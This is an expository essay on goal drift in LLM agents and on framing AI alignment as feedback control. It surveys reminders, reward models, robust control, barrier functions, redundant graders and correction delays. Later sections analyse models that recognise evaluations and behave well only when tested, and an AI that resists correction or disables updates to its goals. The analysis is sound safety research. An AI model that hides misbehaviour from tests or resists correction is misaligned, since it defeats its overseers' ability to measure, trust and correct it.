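Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested the effect of reminding models of their goals during a conversation. Small open models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline bookings. The researchers measured drift as the KL divergence between each model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 when given the same conversation and the original goal. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the estimated level at which drift settles, from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. It also raised an AI judge's ratings by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

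To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted the change in drift D from one turn to the next as

change = a + bD.

If b is negative, drift settles at −a/b, much as leakage gives an integrator a resting point. Under the same equation, a single reminder wears off. With b = −0.5, its effect halves every turn, so only regular reminders keep drift low. In some runs, drift rose again after a reminder. The conversations lasted only about ten turns, and a short random walk would often give a negative b too, so the experiment cannot show that drift stays bounded over long tasks.

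Menon and colleagues tested clearer instructions instead of reminders. They explicitly told the agent to use its entire budget, including money tied up in old stocks. This removed GPT-5 mini's drift after a takeover but made little difference to most other models.

Reminders at fixed turns are open-loop because they do not depend on how far the agent has drifted. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes closing the loop with a second agent, trained by reinforcement learning to detect and correct drift during a task. Detection is difficult because each step can look reasonable by itself. *OPRD* (2026) uses reminders only in training. A teacher model receives notes on what went wrong in a failed attempt, and a student model learns to match the teacher's behaviour without seeing the notes. After training, the agent works without reminders, so this method aims to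 make the agent drift less rather than to correct drift during a task.

Recent agents seem to keep to their goals over much longer tasks when nothing pushes them away. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, on building 3D games from written specifications. Runs averaged about 1,000 model calls, and the longest took 14,407. In the development logs, agents rarely lost track of the goal. Each agent had written acceptance criteria and could test its game as it worked, so it had regular feedback that the investment agents lacked. Even so, the best agent scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the games did what the specifications required.

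## AI alignment as feedback control, and where the comparison fails, 2019 to 2026

Retraining a reward model or reminding an agent of its goal adds a feedback loop to one part of an AI system. Since 2019, several researchers have treated all of AI *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, as a problem of feedback control.

### Four proposals

In 2019 the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked readers to imagine programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without any sensors. To work out all the steering in advance, the programmer would have to predict the weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car. In practice, small errors would add up until the car left the road. Shah compared this with *ambitious value learning*, the plan to learn a utility function that gives the best action in every future situation. New technologies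 will change people's circumstances and preferences in ways nobody can predict, as wind and traffic do for the car. Shah concluded that any alignment proposal needs a way to take in new information about what people want, though not necessarily at every step or through a separate controller.

*Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (Beren Millidge, 2025) applied the idea to *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself or builds its successor. Millidge argues that much alignment theory assumes developers must get the system's values exactly right before this process starts. That is like aiming a rocket at Mars and never steering it. On a straight path of 500 million km, an aiming error of a thousandth of a degree would make the rocket miss by about 8,700 km, more than the planet's diameter. Real spacecraft don't need such accuracy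 at launch because they correct their course on the way.

Millidge's plan starts with a well-aligned model. After each round of self-improvement, developers would test it for as many kinds of misalignment as possible and correct it by fine-tuning, activation steering or other means. The controller could be much simpler than the system it controls, as a thermostat is simpler than the air currents in a room. This matters because people will have to supervise systems more capable than their tools. But a thermostat controls a single quantity, and its heater reliably pushes it in a known direction. Millidge accepts that corrections to an AI system would have to be at least that reliable.

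Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, wants alignment research to use formal control theory, because results from tests of particular models are hard to generalise or compare. Perrier also divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware to society, so that researchers can say where each safeguard acts and how it affects the others. A toy model links two layers. The training process changes the model's weights w by an update u, and a measured behaviour y depends on the weights:

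next w = w − u + noise, y = c · w + noise.

A Kalman filter estimates the weights from y, and a linear rule chooses the updates. For a linear system with normally distributed noise, designing the filter and the rule separately gives the best combination.

The toy model assumes that developers know both c, which describes how each weight affects the behaviour, and the target value of y. For a language model, they know neither exactly. The paper's control rule also contains no target, so it steers the weights towards zero. To steer them towards ideal values instead, developers would already need to know those values and measure the weights as deviations from them.

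*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes "agent cybernetics", which turns six older ideas into advice for people who build AI agents.

| Idea | Advice |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Make the agent respond to each result before it acts again |
| Requisite variety | Give it enough different actions, and enough ways to represent its situation, for the task |
| Homeostasis | Restate the goal regularly, and revise it only after repeated failure |
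| Black boxes | Probe unfamiliar software with harmless actions before relying on its documentation |
| Second-order cybernetics, which treats the observer as part of the system | Monitor the agent's own reasoning for loops and inconsistencies |
| Channel capacity | Remove text that doesn't help the agent choose its next action |

For a coding agent, the paper suggests restating the specification every 20 to 50 steps, along with a list of the requirements that the program still fails. If the list does not shrink over several checks, a slower loop should reformulate the goal or ask a person. The paper predicts that the most benefit for the least overhead will come from monitors that detect repetition, such as an agent retrying the same failed edit. It is a position paper and has no experiments showing that this advice makes agents more reliable.

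### Does a reward model close the loop?

Training against a frozen reward model closes only the inner loop, around the reward model's score. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues' October 2026 survey states that a reward model closes the loop to human intent, but if it did, training would respond when people's preferences changed. Suppose people who used to prefer long answers now prefer short ones. The frozen reward model still gives long answers higher scores, so training keeps making answers longer. If the policy's answers become shorter by accident, their scores fall and training lengthens them again.

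The survey's statement is more accurate if developers keep retraining the reward model on fresh judgments, but even then the loop tracks only what the labellers approve of. Wang and colleagues describe the situation better when they call the reward model's fidelity to the true goal the "binding constraint" on how far an agent can improve. They expect work on the reward model to help more than an equal effort to enlarge the policy.

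Rodríguez Abella and colleagues also cover *test-time alignment*, in which a controller acts while the model generates text. One method puts a single token before every prompt and adjusts it to prevent toxic text. This provides feedback during use, which ordinary RLHF lacks because the weights no longer change. But a classifier measures the toxicity, so this feedback also relies on a learned score.

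### An unknown setpoint

A driver knows the destination, but Shah concedes that people do not know exactly what they want from AI and so cannot always give adequate feedback. Because they learn what they want partly by using AI systems, which can influence them as ChatGPT's flattering update did, the plant (the AI system) can change the setpoint (what people want).

A commenter on Millidge's post adds that nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement, so nobody can plot a course towards good values and hold a system to it. Millidge's argument already allows for some ignorance, since a rough model of the plant is usually enough near a working state, and successful control keeps the plant near that state. This is a good answer to ignorance about the plant, but it doesn't explain how to choose the target. A thermostat can hold a room at 65°F without a theory of heat, but someone has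 to choose that temperature.

A better reply is that developers can enforce limits without knowing the ideal. Engineers use a *control barrier function* h, which measures the distance to a limit, and require

dh/dt ≥ −ah,

so that the system may approach the limit only more and more slowly. Suppose a toxicity score must stay below 0.5 and is now 0.3, which leaves a margin of 0.2. If each new token may use up at most 10% of the margin, the next one can raise the score to 0.32 at most, and the margin never reaches zero. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe a filter of this general kind, which removes words that would break a safety constraint.

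Limits work for harms that people can name and measure, but within those limits the system still needs another guide to what people want. Developers can also keep a system close to a model they already find acceptable, which is roughly what Millidge proposes, but this also preserves that model's faults.

### No independent sensor

Another commenter on Millidge's post argues that control theory does not help with alignment, because controllers are "only as good as the feedback you send them" and alignment has no reliable measure of how far a model is from its target. If developers had such a measure, they could adjust the weights directly and would not need control theory.

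The first half of this argument is too strong, because direct adjustment can go wrong even when the measurement is perfect. If each update subtracts 2.5 times the current error, an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing. Penalty weights can also wind up when the measured divergence is exact. But the commenter is right about faulty feedback, because a better controller follows a faulty sensor more closely, as integral action did with the faulty thermometer.

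Millidge replies that an AI system is unusually easy to observe, because its developers can read every weight, every activation and all the code. But developers can't measure alignment just by reading the weights. Millidge acknowledges that measuring it would probably take large advances in *interpretability*, the study of what a network's internal activity means.

Several imperfect sensors can be better than one. Stein's lecture "Respect the Unstable" explains how aircraft designers build reliable controllers from unreliable parts. With majority voting, they need 2f + 1 copies to survive f failures, so three copies can tolerate one fault. Voting does not help if every copy contains the same design error, so the Airbus A320 uses four dissimilar channels, built from two brands of microprocessor, with software that different teams wrote in different programming languages.

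The same calculation applies to AI systems that grade other AI systems. Suppose two graders each miss 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad answers get past both graders. If half of each grader's misses come from a shared cause, such as the same training data, about 5.3% get past both. Combining different kinds of check, such as behavioural tests, interpretability and human review, should reduce the overlap, but it also makes disagreements harder to interpret. Stein notes that dissimilar channels give slightly different readings even when all of them work, so engineers must decide how large a difference counts as a fault.

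Some outputs may be too hard for anyone to judge. Shah expects AI tools to help people evaluate them, which seems necessary for long proofs or large programs. But the tools then become part of the sensor, and a tool with the same training as the system under test may make the same mistakes.

### Errors that optimisation seeks out

Training on a learned reward moves the policy towards whatever outputs the reward model overrates, whereas wind pushes a ship the same way whether or not its compass is faulty. Shah points out that feedback controllers can have guarantees even against hostile forces, but only if those forces stay below a known size.

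*Robust control* is the branch of control theory that deals with such bounds. The engineer specifies a set of possible errors and chooses the controller that performs best in the worst case. The same approach gives an exact result for learned rewards. Let r(y) be the true quality of an output y, and suppose its score s(y) is never wrong by more than b. If ŷ is the output with the highest score and y* is the best one, then

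r(ŷ) ≥ s(ŷ) − b ≥ s(y*) − b ≥ r(y*) − 2b.

If no score is wrong by more than b, the policy loses at most 2b, however hard it optimises. For example, if scores are wrong by at most half a point, the loss is at most one point.

Overoptimisation can be severe because reward models have no such bound on outputs unlike their training data. If the possible error b(y) varies between outputs, a cautious policy can maximise s(y) − b(y), the lowest quality that y might have. The same steps then give

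r(ŷ) ≥ r(y*) − 2b(y*).

The loss now depends only on how uncertain the best output's score is, so large errors in other outputs' scores do no harm. Suppose answer A scores 5 with an error of at most 1, and answer B scores 9 with an error of at most 8. An ordinary maximiser chooses B, whose true quality might be only 1, while the cautious policy chooses A, whose quality is at least 4. Dai and colleagues' method, which gives unfamiliar text a fixed low value, follows a similar principle but lacks the guarantee.

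Perrier replies to the objection from Goodhart's law that the law threatens any method that optimises, and that robust and game-theoretic control can at least account for attempts to exploit the objective. But the guarantee depends on a correct bound, which robust control doesn't supply. An engineer can look up the strongest wind on record, but nobody can check a reward model on every possible text. If developers train a network to estimate the bound b(y), that network is a second sensor, and optimisation will favour outputs whose uncertainty it underestimates.

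### A plant that recognises its tests

A furnace behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it, but an AI model may not. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

Recognition can make a test result misleading even when the test itself is sound. Let b be the rate at which a model misbehaves in ordinary use and q the share of tests it recognises, and suppose it behaves well in those. Then

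measured rate = (1 − q) × b.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and it recognises half of the tests and behaves well in those. Tests then find a misbehaviour rate of 5%. If developers train against the failures and the measured rate falls to 2.5%, that could mean the model misbehaves half as often, or that it misbehaves as often as before but now recognises 75% of the tests.

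Wang and colleagues explain that an observer can learn enough about a system from its inputs and outputs if the probes bring out the differences that matter. A system that recognises the probes can hide those differences, which removes a condition the black-box approach depends on.

Perrier proposes game theory for systems that respond to one another. The analyst looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Suppose cheating gains a model 1 point if nobody checks the task and loses it 9 points if someone does. Cheating then loses points on average if developers randomly check more than 10% of tasks. Now suppose the model detects nine out of ten checks, never mistakes ordinary work for a check, and might cheat only when it detects no check. Developers must then check about 53% of tasks for the same deterrence.

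This calculation assumes the model is a player with fixed, known payoffs, but training may not produce such a model. Perrier also acknowledges that an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Still, the example shows how important it is to make tests look like ordinary use. Interpretability is another approach, since it examines the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

Millidge's plan relies partly on the model's cooperation, because a well-aligned system would want to stay aligned and would not work against its controller. That may be true, but the tests are supposed to establish whether the system is well aligned, so developers cannot assume its cooperation when they interpret the results.

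### How late a correction can be

Even an accurate reading can arrive too late, as Wiener warned in 1960. Suppose x is a model's deviation from the behaviour its developers want, and they correct it in proportion to a reading that is T days old:

dx/dt = −K x(t − T).

This loop is stable only if KT is below π/2 (about 1.57). At that value, x = cos(Kt) is a solution. The delay is then a quarter of a cycle, so the correction is strongest just as the deviation passes through zero, and the swings neither grow nor fade.

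Dawson's *Recitation 23*, a set of course notes on feedback, describes the same limit in terms of phase. An integrator already shifts a sine wave by a quarter of a cycle, and a delay shifts it further without making it smaller. Frank's *Control Theory Tutorial* (2018) adds that the stronger the feedback, the shorter the delay that can destabilise it.

If developers set K at 0.5 per day, their results can be at most 3.1 days old. With results a week old, KT is 3.5, and the deviation swings more and more widely. To prevent this, they would have to reduce K below 0.22 per day, which makes every correction slower. For the safety margin of 45 degrees in Dawson's example, they would have to halve that limit.

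So far the deviation changes only when someone corrects it. If it also grows by itself at a rate p, the equation becomes

dx/dt = px − K x(t − T).

The correction must be stronger than the growth, so K must exceed p. It must also be weak enough to avoid an oscillation that grows. At the upper limit, the oscillation has a frequency ω that satisfies

K cos(ωT) = p and K sin(ωT) = ω.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan(ωT) = ω/p. With θ = ωT, this is

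tan(θ)/θ = 1/(pT).

For angles between zero and a quarter of a cycle, the left side is greater than 1, so a solution exists only if pT is below 1. As pT approaches 1, the upper limit on K falls to p, leaving no value of K that works. Proportional feedback can therefore stabilise the plant only if the delay is shorter than 1/p, or about 1.44 doubling times.

If a fault doubles every week, its growth rate p is 0.099 per day, and the longest delay that proportional feedback can tolerate is just over ten days.

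| Age of the test results | Values of K that work, per day |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.10 to 1.51 |
| 5 days | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| 9 days | 0.099 to 0.117 |
| 12 days | None |

Other control designs change how much delay is tolerable, but delay remains a problem. A controller that also responds to how fast the deviation is changing can tolerate up to twice the delay. *All-stabilizing proportional controllers for first-order bi-proper systems with time delay* (2016) finds limits between one and two time constants for one class of plants and between zero and one for another. Frank describes the *Smith predictor*, which uses a model of the plant to estimate its present output before the delayed measurement arrives. Developers have no such model of self-improvement, and the standard Smith predictor does not work on unstable plants.

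Nobody has measured a growth rate p for misalignment, and it may not grow exponentially. The calculation gives the condition under which late corrections fail, but it does not predict that they will.

### Respect for unstable plants

Stein's lecture shows how little room an unstable plant leaves its controller. Stein measures a controller by its *sensitivity*, the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without. Values below 1 mean that feedback helps, and values above 1 mean that it makes things worse. For a plant with one unstable growth rate p, the logarithm of sensitivity, added up over all frequencies, has a fixed total:

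∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = πp.

For a stable plant, the total is zero, so an improvement at one frequency always causes a deterioration at another. Instability adds to the deterioration. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, had an instability that grew at 6 per second, and its structure and computers responded predictably only up to about 40 radians per second. Suppose the designer wants good control up to 3 radians per second. The smallest possible peak in sensitivity is then

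e^((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.7.

At some frequencies, feedback unavoidably amplified disturbances by about 70%. No design team met the usual military safety margin, and the aircraft needed an exemption to fly. It then completed 374 test flights without incident, so a thin margin can be enough when engineers know the plant well. By Stein's rule of thumb, a controller should be able to act at frequencies at least ten times the growth rate. Applied loosely to the fault that doubles every week, this would require test results no more than about a day old.

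Stein's second example is the Chernobyl accident of 1986. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam strengthened the reaction and a stronger reaction made more steam. Rules prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat, but the operators held the reactor at 200. They withdrew most of the control rods, leaving six to eight where the rules required 30, and disabled two sets of automatic shutdown circuits. When the power began to rise, the control system inserted the available rods at full speed, but they acted too weakly and too slowly to stop the rise. The power reached an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

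Stein estimates a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second from the final surge. At 2 per second, a proportional controller could tolerate a delay of at most half a second, even if its rods had unlimited strength. Stein criticises the designers for relying on written rules when they could have installed hardware to enforce them. An AI developer whose only safeguard is a policy that staff can override under pressure has the same weakness.

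### Resistance and pausing

Unlike a control rod, an AI system might resist correction, and Shah describes a reason why. Suppose a system chooses actions by its current estimate of what people want, and people keep updating that estimate. Judged by the current estimate, any future change looks like a loss, so disabling the updates may look like a good plan.

A commenter on Millidge's post uses a similar idea to argue that Millidge has misunderstood the pessimists. In the commenter's account, they fear that the first system already has the wrong goals and accepts correction only because it is too weak to resist, not that a small initial error grows with each round. As the system becomes more capable, it may learn that preventing correction serves its goals. The commenter doubts that this will happen, but the rocket analogy does not cover the possibility, because a rocket does not learn to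 resist steering.

The unstable plant in the Gripen example could not recover once its deviation exceeded 1. In general the limit is U/p, where U is the strongest available correction and p is the growth rate. If the system's progress halves U and doubles p, the limit falls from 1 to 0.25, and a deviation of 0.5 that was recoverable before no longer is.

Millidge's main reply to the problem of delay is that developers can pause an AI system, whereas nobody can pause an aircraft in flight. Suppose each round of self-improvement multiplies the deviation by a, and developers subtract k times their latest reading. If they wait for the tests before starting the next round, then

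next x = (a − k)x,

and some k works for any a. With a = 3 and k = 2.5, the deviation halves every round. If the results always arrive one round late, the equation becomes

next x = ax − k × previous x,

which settles only if k < 1 and a < 1 + k. No correction then works once a reaches 2. Pausing therefore removes the limit that delay imposes, as long as developers can make a large enough correction.

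This reply is strong for a model in a laboratory, because stored weights do not change while the tests run. It is weaker for a model already in use, because pausing training does not stop deployed copies from acting or users from coming to rely on them. Pausing also delays a company that has competitors. Millidge considers a general pause in AI progress very unlikely, and the same commercial pressure would discourage a single developer from pausing for long between rounds.

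A pause also gives the tests more time without making them more accurate, so it does not help if a model passes because it recognises them. Millidge expects a mostly aligned system to accept being paused, or at least not to resist strongly. The commenter's argument concerns a system that is not mostly aligned, so developers would have to secure their ability to pause such a system while it is still weak.

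Wang and colleagues apply pauses to single actions. They sort an agent's computer commands into those that only read information, those that people can undo and those that destroy something. A destructive command would need a trial run and a person's approval, however confident the agent was. This prevents some irreversible harm even if nobody has detected a fault in the agent's goals, but it depends on sorting the commands correctly and on reviewers who understand what they approve.
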